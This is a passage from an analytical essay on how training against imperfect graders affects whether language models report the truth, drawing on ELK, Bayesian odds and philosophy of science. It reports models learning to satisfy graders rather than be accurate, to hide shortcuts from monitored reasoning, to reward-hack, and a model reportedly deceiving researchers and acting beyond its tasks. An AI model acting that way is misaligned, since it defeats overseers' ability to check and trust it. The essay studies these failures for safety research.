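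*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined methods for getting accurate answers on tasks that people can't grade, and found none of them reliable. Some of these methods use easy questions with known answers, and others use no answers at all. On a task of choosing the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, performance fell when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

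### Whether simplicity favours the truthful reporter

When two reporters score equally well, something other than the grades must determine which one training produces. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. This might favour the translator, which only needs to map the system's concepts to ours, over the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason.

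Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The size of the human model is fixed, but the dictionary may have to grow as the system's own picture of the world becomes larger and stranger. If the system represents a room as fields and atoms, the definition of how many people are in it could be very long. At some point, simulating a person would be simpler than translating.

They are more hopeful about penalising slow reporters. The system has already worked out what is happening, and a translator can reuse that work, whereas a simulator must infer from the video what a human would conclude. But if the training questions are easy for people, this inference is quick and the translator may still be slower. The Alignment Research Center later received many other proposals, including one to reward reporters whose answers are more variable. According to its *ELK prize results*, a simulator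 could earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories consistent with the video.

The 2021 report looks for a method that works in every conceivable case, so these counterexamples only have to be possible. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. A method that fails in some conceivable case might still work on the models people actually build. Language models give an extra reason to doubt this, because they start out as predictors of human writing and so already have much of what a simulator needs.

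The dictionary is also short only if a model represents truth similarly across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but failed on lies told to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. So a short dictionary seems to exist, but probes trained on only a few kinds of claim may not find it. The gap between lies told to please and the other kinds was wider in chat models than in the same models before their later training.

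In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asked whether training favours truth when the data contain as many errors as correct answers. He trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in this test, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the largest model gave the correct solution 49%. With a different false rule, training slightly favoured the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Two experiments meant to show that models prefer truth because it takes less space to store failed to show it.

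The errors of an analyst who always overlooks withdrawn forecasts are more systematic than random. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest that a preference for simplicity may help a model ignore scattered mistakes in its grades, but that systematic mistakes can make a bad rule of thumb the simplest way to score well.

Their remedy is to tell the model how good its grader is. They gave a model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answers and asked whether each answer was correct. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one. Each question came with a label stating how easily the grader could be swayed. After training, the researchers tested the model with a label it had never seen, for a grader who could not be swayed at all. It accepted an average of 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48%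 for models trained without labels. The method worked in six of nine runs.

This approach more or less accepts that the model will learn to satisfy its grader, and has it try to satisfy a better grader than any used in its training. The researchers could write accurate labels because they had designed the grader's flaw, but the pension fund can't label its analyst's blind spots unless someone has already found them.

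Developers could also reward honesty directly. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit that they had given a false answer, and the models became more honest in other situations too. The researchers then trained on hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the wider honesty disappeared when the admissions it learned matched the facts, but much of it came back when they matched what the model believed. This suggests that models can learn a general habit of reporting what they believe, which is encouraging for the direct translator. But to train that habit on hard questions, developers need to know what the model believes, which is what they wanted the reporter to tell them.

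## How training on a grade differs from discarding failures

The pension fund tried thirty models and kept the three that quoted accurately, without changing any of them. A developer who trains a model on an analyst's verdicts starts with one model and changes it after every batch of answers. Van Fraassen's explanation fits the fund's procedure well but the developer's less well, and the differences between the two procedures can make a passing record much weaker evidence about unchecked claims.

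### Where the candidates come from

In van Fraassen's picture, people devise theories and observation then eliminates some of them. They usually want to explain something, and they build on what they already believe. For example, in 1900 the physicist Paul Drude proposed an account of how metals carry electricity and heat. Wiedemann and Franz had found decades earlier that the ratio of the two conductivities is about the same for many metals at a given temperature. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, describes how Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas, applied the existing theory of gases to them, and derived the ratio.

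The training algorithm takes the grades on a batch of answers and works out, for each of billions of parameters, whether a small increase would make the better-graded answers more or less likely. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes those answers more likely, the model writes new answers, and the process repeats. When an experiment refutes a theory, physicists still have to think of a better one, but the training algorithm calculates the next version of the model directly from the grades.

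Scientists adjust numbers too, so the contrast isn't absolute. Ptolemy chose the sizes and speeds of his circles to fit observations of the planets. But he adjusted only a few numbers, within a picture of the heavens that he held for other reasons. A model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its designers chose its structure because it learns well, not because it resembles anything about toll roads.

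Drude's theory was also wrong. His electrons were far too slow, and he greatly overestimated how much heat they could hold, but the two errors nearly cancelled when he calculated the ratio. Pizzochero rightly calls this a coincidence, since nothing in Drude's procedure pushed the errors toward cancelling. Training does push them that way. If one part of a model overestimates a road's traffic and another underestimates the toll per vehicle, the revenue figure can still come out right and earn full marks, and the algorithm then changes neither part. Cancelling errors are therefore ordinary in a system that someone has adjusted until its totals were right.

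### One model and no breeding population

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, reproduce at different rates and resemble their parents. The differences come from mutations, which arise whether or not they would help. Training usually involves a single model, which neither dies nor reproduces, and the algorithm computes each change from the grades. If van Fraassen's mouse were trained this way, the same mouse would survive every chase, and the trainer would then adjust its nerves slightly in the direction that would have made it run sooner.

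An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes the difference precise. Let *z* be how much of some trait an individual has and *w* the number of offspring it leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of *z* changes by

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring, and E(*w* × Δ*z*) is the average of that difference over the parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

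We can treat a discarded model as one that leaves no offspring and a retained model as one that leaves a single exact copy. For the pension fund, Δ*z* is then zero. The shortlisted models quote more accurately on average than the original thirty did, although no model improved. For the developer there is only one individual, so the covariance, which is the term van Fraassen's explanation is about, is zero and the whole change comes from Δ*z*.

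Training still involves a population if we look at answers instead of models. A batch contains several answers to the same question, and those with better grades become more common in later batches. In an idealised version of training, an answer's share grows at a rate proportional to its reward minus the average reward. Biologists use the same equation for competing types of organism. But unlike organisms, which each carry their own genes, the answers all come from one set of parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely also affects answers to other questions.

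### A trait that training produces

Leplin's objection about the Wimbledon finalists applies much less to training than to van Fraassen's account, because training improves a model, as a coach improves a player, as well as selecting, as an entry rule does.

Sober, the philosopher who used the toy with the green balls, drew the same contrast with a classroom. Suppose every child in a room reads at the third-grade level. If the school admitted only children who already read that well, the admission rule explains why the room contains no weaker readers, but not why any particular child can read. If a teacher taught each child to read, the lessons explain each child's ability and therefore also the make-up of the room. Sober thought natural selection was like the admission rule. Karen Neander disagreed, arguing that selection over many generations makes complicated traits more likely to arise,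 and so helps to explain why individuals have them. Whoever is right about natural selection, training is like the lessons, because the adjustments explain why the same network that used to misquote now quotes accurately.

The developer can therefore explain why this particular model quotes so well. At each of many training steps, quotations that matched the file received higher grades than quotations that didn't, and the algorithm made matching more likely. The model's conclusions have a similar explanation, since those the analyst accepted received higher grades than those the analyst rejected. These are selection explanations of an individual model's success, which van Fraassen's critics said he couldn't give.

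Leplin could still ask what about the model lets it pass. A teacher's lessons explain why a child can read, but not whether the child sounds out the letters or recognises whole words. Similarly, training on the analyst's verdicts might have produced either the direct translator or the human simulator. A realist can therefore accept that training explains the model's success and add that it did so by producing an understanding of toll roads. But the model's record supports that addition less than a similar record supports a theory in physics, because success is hardly surprising in a model that its developers kept adjusting until it succeeded.

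### What a grade does to the odds of a right answer

Training doesn't push equally hard toward every answer that a grader likes. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, partly to stop it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Let *q* be the probability that the starting model gives a certain answer, *p* the probability that the trained model gives it, and *r* its reward. The developer then wants the largest possible value of

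average of *r* − *β* × average of ln(*p*/*q*)

where both averages run over the answers that the trained model gives. The number *β* (beta) sets the price of change. With a large *β* the model stays close to where it began, and with a small one it can move a long way to gain a little reward.

Suppose a question has a right answer R and a plausible wrong answer W, and the model shifts a tiny amount of probability, *ε*, from W to R.

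1. The average reward changes by *ε*(*r*_R − *r*_W).
2. The penalty changes by *βε*[ln(*p*_R/*q*_R) − ln(*p*_W/*q*_W)].
3. At the best compromise, no such shift brings a net gain, so these two changes are equal.
4. Dividing by *βε* and removing the logarithms gives the trained odds:

*p*_R/*p*_W = (*q*_R/*q*_W) × exp((*r*_R − *r*_W)/*β*)

The same reasoning applies to any pair of answers, so the best *p* is proportional to *q* × exp(*r*/*β*). This has the form of Bayes's rule, with the starting odds in place of the prior odds and the exponential in place of the Bayes factor. But a Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, whereas the exponential depends only on how much more reward one answer earns than the other.

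Suppose a certain road's tolls won't cover its debt. Before this training, the document model reaches that conclusion three times as often as the opposite one, so the right answer has odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The withdrawn traffic forecast is on page 412, and analysts rarely read that far, so they accept the wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, the wrong answer's average reward is 0.5 higher. If *β* is 0.25, training multiplies the right answer's odds by exp(−0.5/0.25) = exp(−2), or about 0.135. That reduces them to about 0.41 to 1, a probability of 29%. But the share of the model's answers that analysts accept, which is the developer's only measure of success, has risen from 52.5% to about 76%.

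If analysts accepted both answers equally often, the factor would be exp(0) = 1 and the odds would stay at 3 to 1. A grader who can't tell the two answers apart leaves the model as accurate on that question as it was before. If analysts preferred the right answer by 0.5, the odds would rise to about 22 to 1, or 96%. A smaller *β* makes either preference count for more:

| Grader's preference | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.25 | *β* = 0.1 |
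|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer earns 0.5 more | 65% right | 29% right | 2% right |
| Equal rewards | 75% right | 75% right | 75% right |
| Right answer earns 0.5 more | 83% right | 96% right | 99.8% right |

The wrong answer becomes the more common one once its lead in reward exceeds *β* × ln 3. When *β* is 0.25, a lead of 0.28 is enough. In an idealised version of training, where each answer's share grows in proportion to its reward, training for longer has the same effect as lowering *β*.

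### When the formula reduces to filtering

The developer could instead leave the starting model alone, have it write many answers, and keep the ones an analyst accepts. This filtering multiplies the odds by the ratio of the acceptance rates, 0.4/0.9, which lowers them from 3 to 1 to 1.33 to 1, so the right answer would make up 57% of the answers kept. Filtering also favours the wrong answer, but one round can't change the odds by more than that ratio. Training has no such limit, since a lower *β* can bring the odds as close to zero as the developer likes. To lower the odds as much as training with *β* at 0.25 does, the developer would need between two and three rounds of filtering, with a new analyst making independent mistakes in each.

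That difference exists because the analysts are inconsistent. A program that checks quotations always gives the same verdict on the same answer, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. All passing answers then have equal rewards, so training doesn't change the odds between them. It multiplies the odds of a passing answer against a failing one by exp(1/*β*), which is about 22,000 when *β* is 0.1 and about 485 million when it is 0.05. As *β* approaches zero, the failing answers disappear and the passing ones keep their original proportions, as they do with filtering.

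So with a consistent pass-or-fail grader, a model trained to the formula's optimum would be right about as often as the answers that survive a filter. The formula describes only this ideal end point, so if training is still more dangerous than filtering in such cases, the extra danger must come from how the algorithm searches.

### The same test used in two ways

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in March 2025 in which the outcome depends on how the search is done. The candidates are whole models, and the good ones are aligned, meaning they have the aims their developers intended. The developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but a random idea from the list works only 10% of the time. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

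Suppose the developers use the test only at the end of training and throw away any model that fails. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. Half of the 18 survivors are therefore aligned. The developers would need five or six training runs on average to get one survivor, but that survivor would be five times as likely to be aligned as a model chosen at random.

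Now suppose they add the test to the training itself, as a penalty for failing. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so that small changes to the parameters will turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. The 81 misaligned models that would have failed now pass but remain misaligned, and the one aligned model that would have failed now passes too. All 100 models pass, and 10% are aligned. The Bayes factor for passing, which was 0.9/0.1 = 9 when the developers used the test as a filter, drops to 1. MacDermott admits that the 10% figure isn't a mathematical result, because it depends on the path that training takes through the possible models.

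For the same hundred models, with *β* near zero, the formula takes all the weight from the 82 that fail and divides it among the 18 that pass in proportion to the weight they already have. Aligned models end up with 50% of the total. Training can't move weight so freely. It starts with one model and changes it in short steps, so a misaligned model that fails will usually become a misaligned model that passes long before it becomes an aligned one.

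MacDermott adds a story about two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stands on a street corner and asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster giving the question, the prize and the corner where he will be standing. The first person to read the poster asks ChatGPT for the translation, walks round the corner and collects the money. Alice's winner is much more likely to speak French than the average pedestrian, but Bob's isn't.

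In the training example, the algorithm makes the changes, and the models don't need to know that a test exists. The danger therefore doesn't depend on candidates trying to cheat, although the story could suggest that it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an October 2026 report in which Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the report, the model came to mention its shortcuts less often, although signs of the shortcuts became more common.

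### What a step-by-step search can reach

Training can also produce answers that filtering would almost never find. Suppose analysts like six features of a conclusion that have no bearing on whether it is right, such as a confident tone, figures to two decimal places, and a mention of a rating agency. Each appears independently in one in ten drafts, so all six appear together in one in a million. A developer who generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the most of these features will usually get three or four of them.

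If each feature adds 0.5 to the reward and *β* is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of each feature by exp(5), or about 148. The odds go from 1 to 9 to about 16 to 1, and all six features appear together in roughly 70% of drafts. The algorithm can achieve this because each feature raises the reward by itself, so each can become common separately. If analysts accepted only drafts with all six, the algorithm would hardly ever have an accepted draft to reinforce, and training would be as ineffective as filtering.

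Training on a grade resembles the way natural selection builds an eye through small improvements, each useful in itself. Van Fraassen's critics judged scientists' tests too favorably in this respect. They mostly discussed tests that choose among finished theories. A grader that rewards small improvements helps build what it later accepts, and if it consistently rewards something other than being right, training will build that too.

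Habits a model learns in training may also appear on questions that nobody graded. The formula treats each question separately, but a network answers all of them with the same parameters. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports experiments in which reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, led language models to exploit shortcuts. The shortcuts carried over to new tasks and became more frequent as the models grew more capable, even while the models also made real progress. A habit of checking a file's later pages could presumably carry over too. Filtering gives a model neither kind of habit, because it leaves the model unchanged.

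### When training on the test does more good than filtering

A published response to MacDermott rejects any general rule that developers should keep their tests out of training. It argues from the odds form of Bayes's rule that a change in training can affect the odds before the test as well as the test's Bayes factor. In MacDermott's example, training ruins the test but leaves the share of aligned models at 10%. However, training on the test might also raise that share.

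In his example, filtering gives a 50% chance that a model is aligned. If training on the test made 60% of models aligned but left the test useless as evidence, the developers would still do better than with filtering. If training raised the share only to 30%, they would do worse, unless the test still provided some evidence of alignment. With a share of 30% and a Bayes factor of 3, the odds of alignment are 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of about 56%, slightly better than filtering.

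The response gives a reason to expect such gains early in training. A weak model may be unable to pass a test without having the property being tested, and it may keep that property as it becomes more capable. Similarly, some tests of character work on children but not on adults. On this view, even asking a model whether it is aligned might be useful if developers ask early and then use training that makes honest models capable more easily than it does dishonest ones. By the end, every model would answer yes, so the question would be useless as a test, but more of the models might be aligned.

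This is a real possibility, but the example assumes a form of training that favours honest models, and developers who had one would already have solved much of their problem. The response's objection to MacDermott's assumption about neighbouring models is stronger. Even if a misaligned model that passes is close by, whether training reaches it depends on the rest of the reward and on the whole path of training, not only its last steps. If the rest of the reward favours the failing version by 10 units, a penalty of 1 unit for failing won't change much.

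As one reader objected, MacDermott's 50% also depends on the ideas being independent. But alignment might be easy, so that most of the ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will get a passing model either way, so the chance that it is aligned is 10%, the same as if they had trained on the test. They can still learn something from the number of failures before the first pass. The chance of alignment is 50% if the first attempt passes, 10% if the first pass follows one failure, and about 1% if it follows two. Boyce's customer was in a similar position, since somebody was bound to send in a correct guess.

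The response therefore recommends using good tests on trial runs to identify bad ideas and drop them, instead of repeatedly drawing from the same list and keeping whatever passes. MacDermott's main point still holds in a narrower form despite these objections. When someone has trained a model to pass a particular test, we can infer little about what a pass now means from the test's accuracy on models trained without it. We also can't tell from the pass alone whether the training improved the model.

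MacDermott also acknowledges that his filter would achieve little with a poor test or poor candidates. If 1% of models are aligned and those are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Selection by release decisions

Developers discard whole models as well as adjusting them, and van Fraassen's picture fits the discarding quite closely. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had reportedly planned to launch it in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests and to do things outside its assigned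 tasks. Customers who later notice that the models on sale rarely behave like this will be seeing only the models that developers kept, much as we see only mice that run from cats.

The shelved model failed its tests after it had been trained, so the tests were sensitive to something that training had left in place or produced, and a filter needs that sensitivity.

The value of a pass at this stage depends partly on how closely the tests resemble the model's training. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on an earlier model, OpenAI revised the alignment section to make clear which evaluations it had built after training. It also explained how training was related to one of its honeypot tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In the revised card, OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other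 settings. A held-out test built after training is the closest thing a developer has to Alice's question on the street corner. Its grades can't have shaped the model's parameters, although the model may have trained on something very similar.

Release decisions are similar to filtering only if the developer makes little use of the results. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers don't draw candidates at random until one passes. They use earlier scores to choose what to try next, so the test has some influence on later models even if it is never part of the reward. This influence is usually much weaker than that of training on the grade. If developers learned only whether each model passed, twenty release decisions would give them at most twenty yes-or-no answers, while a single training run can use many thousands of grades. In practice, they also read the transcripts of the failures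 and learn far more from them than from the pass-or-fail results.

After a model fails a test, the value of a later pass as evidence depends on how the developer responds to the failure. Suppose a document model fails its release test because it missed that a forecast had been withdrawn. If the developer goes back to an earlier model and tries a different way of training it to read long files, a later pass on the same test is still fairly good evidence of how well it reads them. But if the developer instead writes 500 training examples about withdrawn forecasts and grades the model on them until it stops failing, the next pass will show mainly that the model now detects withdrawn forecasts. It might still miss a loan guarantee that expires before the debt does.

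## Whether success on new checks restores the argument for accuracy

When a developer has trained a model to pass a particular test, the obvious remedy is a held-out check, with items that played no part in training or choosing the model. If a document model trained to notice withdrawn forecasts also notices a loan guarantee that expires too early, its training doesn't obviously explain why. A realist might hope that such successes restore the no-miracles argument.

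### A no-miracles argument for AI systems

The philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel proposed a no-miracles argument for AI in 2024. They first rejected the version of the argument that considers one theory at a time because, as critics had already objected, it ignores how few theories may be approximately true.

Their repair comes from Dawid and Hartmann, who add something that people can count, the share of theories in a field that succeed. Call that share *s*. Let *a* be the chance that an approximately true theory succeeds, *b* the chance that any other theory does, and *p* the share of theories that are approximately true. Then

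*s* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

In the three philosophers' illustration, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.3, so *p* is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 are approximately true. Of those, 225 succeed, as do 75 of the other 750, so three quarters of the successful theories are approximately true.

For AI systems, they replaced "approximately true" with "accurately represents its target", because a neural network contains no sentences that could be true or false. A map contains hardly any either, but it can show the course of the Nile correctly or incorrectly. They also applied the argument to everything a system uses to produce its outputs, rather than to one law at a time. In the 1840s, Le Verrier worked out where to look for Neptune by combining Newton's law of gravitation with several other assumptions, including a rule about the spacing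 of the planets that is far from true. A system can likewise be accurate overall and still contain inaccurate parts like that rule.

Their main example was AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a competition that compares such predictions with shapes measured by experiment. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. They argued that a system that systematically misrepresented proteins would be far less likely to do so well. They claimed only that their argument is as good as the one about scientific theories, and allowed that an anti-realist might use that comparison to discredit both arguments.

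They dismissed van Fraassen's selection explanation by quoting Leplin on the Wimbledon finalists. Explaining how engineers arrived at AlphaFold 2 is different from explaining why it succeeds in its present state. They wrote that it would predict just as well if it had popped into existence fully formed.

This is right about what explains AlphaFold 2's success, but the system's history still affects what that success is evidence for. If a network with random parameters predicted protein shapes to within an atom's width, it would be very hard to believe that the network was inaccurate, since almost no inaccurate network would do this by accident. But when engineers adjust a network until its outputs match a set of known answers, they make success more likely whether or not the network is accurate. The history therefore affects *b*, the chance that an inaccurate system succeeds, and the argument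 needs *b* to be low.

### What happens when inaccurate models also succeed

Suppose, as in the illustration, that a quarter of models are accurate and 90% of those succeed, but that training raises an inaccurate model's chance of success from 10% to 60% or 90%.

| Chance that an inaccurate model succeeds | Share of all models that succeed | Share of successful models that are accurate | Estimate by someone who still assumes 0.1 |
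|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 67.5% | 33% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 25% | 100% |

At 0.9, success tells us nothing, and a successful model is no more likely to be accurate than any other.

The repair itself causes a further problem, shown in the last column. The frequency-based argument infers the share of accurate models from the share that succeed. Training raises the success rate, and anyone who hasn't noticed why will take the higher rate as a sign that accurate models are common. In the middle row, that person infers that 96% of models are accurate when the correct figure is 33%. If *a* and *b* are equal, the formula for *p* gives 0/0, so we can't infer the share of accurate models from the success rate.

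The table keeps the share of accurate models fixed at a quarter, although training may well raise that share also. The table shows only that a high success rate can't establish that training has raised it.

Whether *b* is that high is an empirical question. Ptolemy's astronomy succeeded while being wrong about what moves, and Vafa and colleagues found something similar in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the positions of orbiting planets, and its predictions were accurate on held-out orbits. But when they trained it further to give the force acting on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later study of the same problem, notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens (small units such as words or parts of words) of training data.

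A realist can fairly reply that the network was accurate about orbits, which is all it was trained to predict. But then success on held-out orbits supports only further claims about orbits, which van Fraassen would accept. The result also comes from a network about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and doesn't show how often larger models trained on richer data go wrong in this way.

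Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel have since weakened their conclusion. In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), they argue only that a successful system contains quasi-representations, which are inner states that would count as representations if they were *about* something. Their example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts global weather. They say both realists and anti-realists can accept this weaker conclusion, because it allows a very thin reading of "quasi-representation".

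A weaker conclusion needs less support but is less useful to the pension fund. A human simulator also has plenty of quasi-representations, but they correspond to the analyst's habits, and the fund wants to know about the toll road. In their first paper, the philosophers remarked that it isn't always obvious what a system has learned to represent. This hardly matters for AlphaFold 2, whose predictions are checked against laboratory measurements, but it matters much more when a person judges whether a model passes.

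### Whether a theory gains more from data it was not built to fit

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence counts for more if a theory wasn't built to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory that predicts a surprising result must be true, because it couldn't do so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

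Roger White gave a careful version of the distinction in 2003. A theory that entails a fact accommodates it if the theorist constructed the theory to do so, and predicts it otherwise. White compares a theorist to an archer, whose hits may or may not show good aim. If she designed her theory to fit the data, we already know why it fits, so the fit is no evidence of how reliably her methods lead to the truth. If she didn't, the fit is some evidence that her methods are reliable, which is a reason to trust the rest of her theory.

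Patrick Maher illustrated the difference in 1988 with an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Most of us would trust the second person about the hundredth toss. Someone who was guessing would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so even if reliable methods of predicting coin tosses are extremely rare, this person probably has one.

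Accommodated evidence isn't always weak. In Deborah Mayo's example, a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores. The teacher built the claim about the average to fit the scores, but it is still about as well supported as a claim can be, because a false claim would not have fitted them. Mayo thinks we should ask how likely a claim would be to pass its test if it were false, which for a trained model is *b*.

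Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. All data contain some noise, and a theorist who tries too hard to match every point will match the noise too. In their example, Annie builds a theory from all the data, while Penny builds hers from the first part and then predicts the rest accurately. Who predicted what makes no difference if we can inspect both theories and weigh how well each fits the data against how many adjustable numbers it has. Otherwise, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit.

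Developers are usually in the second situation. They know how they trained a model, but they can't work out its theory of toll roads from its billions of parameters. They use held-out checks for the reason Hitchcock and Sober give, and the checks work well for that purpose.

But unlike noise, an analyst's habits stay the same from one sample to the next. A model that has learned to overlook what the analyst overlooks has learned a real regularity, though one about the analyst. That regularity holds on new files too, so the model hasn't overfitted in Hitchcock and Sober's sense.

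### The cancer detector and the second hospital

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply White's definitions to trained models. A correct answer is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that answer to that input, and a prediction if it didn't. They then ask what training selects a model to do.

To find out, they trained ResNet18, a fairly small image network, to tell whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contained breast cancer that had spread there. The training patches, up to 32,000, came from one Dutch hospital, and pathologists' markings of the cancer on the slides supplied the correct answers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen cancerous patch as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1. The network's average AUC was 0.98 on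 slides from the same hospital that had been left out of training, and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

A computer scientist would call all of these answers predictions. Pizzochero and Ratti count the correct answers on the first hospital's unseen slides as accommodations. In their view, training selects a network for patterns rather than individual answers, and the unseen slides contain the same patterns as the training slides. Cancer looks the same on the second hospital's slides, but the staining is different, so a correct answer there is partly an accommodation and partly a prediction. A pure prediction would concern an input that shared no patterns with the training data, and the network could get that right only by luck.

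They also propose a prediction score to measure how far an answer lies toward the prediction end. The network's last layer before its answer turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The score is the average distance from a new patch's point to the nearest training points, divided by √2. It is 0 if the new point coincides with those training points and 1 if it is as far from them as this network allows. Using the ten nearest training points, correct answers on the second hospital's patches had a median score of 0.11, and none was above 0.36. Incorrect answers had a median of 0.19. The network was also less confident in correct answers with higher scores.

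Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the calculation for ESM-2, a protein model from Meta with 650 million parameters. They took 300 proteins that had entered a database in 2026, at least four years after the model's training data ended. They hid 15% of the amino acids in each protein and had the model fill them in. For the 5,583 correct answers, the median score with ten neighbours was 0.17.

They conclude that the successes of trained models are mostly accommodations, which leaves the realist with a dilemma. If only pure predictions count as success, models have no successes for the no-miracles argument to explain. If correct answers on unfamiliar data also count, selection explains them, and "the miracle the argument relies on is gone".

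### Doubts about the prediction score

The score should measure how much of an input was new to the training process, but it may not, because it uses distances in the network's own last layer. Training shaped that layer to put cancerous patches in one region and healthy patches in another. A patch that the network classifies confidently will therefore tend to land among the training patches of that class, even if the image would look strange to a pathologist. The network also computes its confidence from the same 512 numbers used for the distances, so it isn't surprising that the score and the confidence are correlated.

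The figures for the first hospital make this worry more serious. Correct answers on that hospital's unseen patches, which the theory treats as pure accommodations, had a median score of 0.10 with one neighbour and 0.18 with a thousand. For the second hospital the medians were 0.10 and 0.19. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity as further evidence that the second hospital's answers are mostly accommodations. But they also hold that the second hospital's patches contain staining patterns on which training never selected the network, and these patterns barely change the score. A network that had learned to ignore staining would place both hospitals' patches in the same region, so the ability that would most impress a realist would itself produce low scores.

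The protein scores are even harder to interpret. The upper limit of 1 holds only if the last layer's numbers are never negative. That is true of ResNet18, but if ESM-2's numbers can be negative, the limit is √2, or about 1.41. Each score also describes a whole protein, so right and wrong answers about the same protein get the same score. A score of 0.17 is low only if unfamiliar proteins score much higher, so it would help to know how a randomly scrambled sequence scores.

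The argument about shared patterns doesn't depend on the score, but anyone who makes it has to explain why Einstein's theory isn't also an accommodation, since the bending of starlight near the sun has something in common with the gravity people already knew about. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that Einstein also relied on principles he hadn't extracted from the data, whereas the constraints on a trained model are generic. This seems right for their cancer detector but less so for AlphaFold 2, whose designers built in facts about geometry and how related proteins fold.

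### What selection on old items leaves unexplained

A realist has a good reply to the dilemma. Training on old items explains why a model does well on those items, but it does not by itself explain why the model does well on new ones.

A second network that simply stored every training patch with its label would have answered every training question correctly, but it would have had to guess at the second hospital. It is equally true of both networks that training removed whatever failed, so this can't explain why one of them reaches 0.94 on tissue that neither had seen. The explanation has to include what the successful network learned, namely that it responds to some feature of cancer that looks much the same in both hospitals.

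Pizzochero and Ratti more or less agree. They explain the result by patterns the hospitals share, and they think success at a new hospital should raise our confidence that the network has found those patterns. The odds form of Bayes's rule shows why. Suppose a network that relies on the look of cancer has a 90% chance of doing well at the second hospital, and one that relies on the first hospital's staining has a 10% chance. Doing well there favors the hypothesis that the network relies on the look of cancer by a Bayes factor of 9. Both networks would do equally well on more slides from the first hospital, so the factor would be 1. Whether we call the success a prediction or an accommodation makes little difference to this calculation.

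So success on new items can be strong evidence, but what it supports depends on which alternatives would have failed. The second hospital used different staining, but the answers counted as correct still came from pathologists' marks. If pathologists generally overlook very small tumours, a network that has learned to overlook them too will not score worse for it at another hospital.

### New items marked by the old grader

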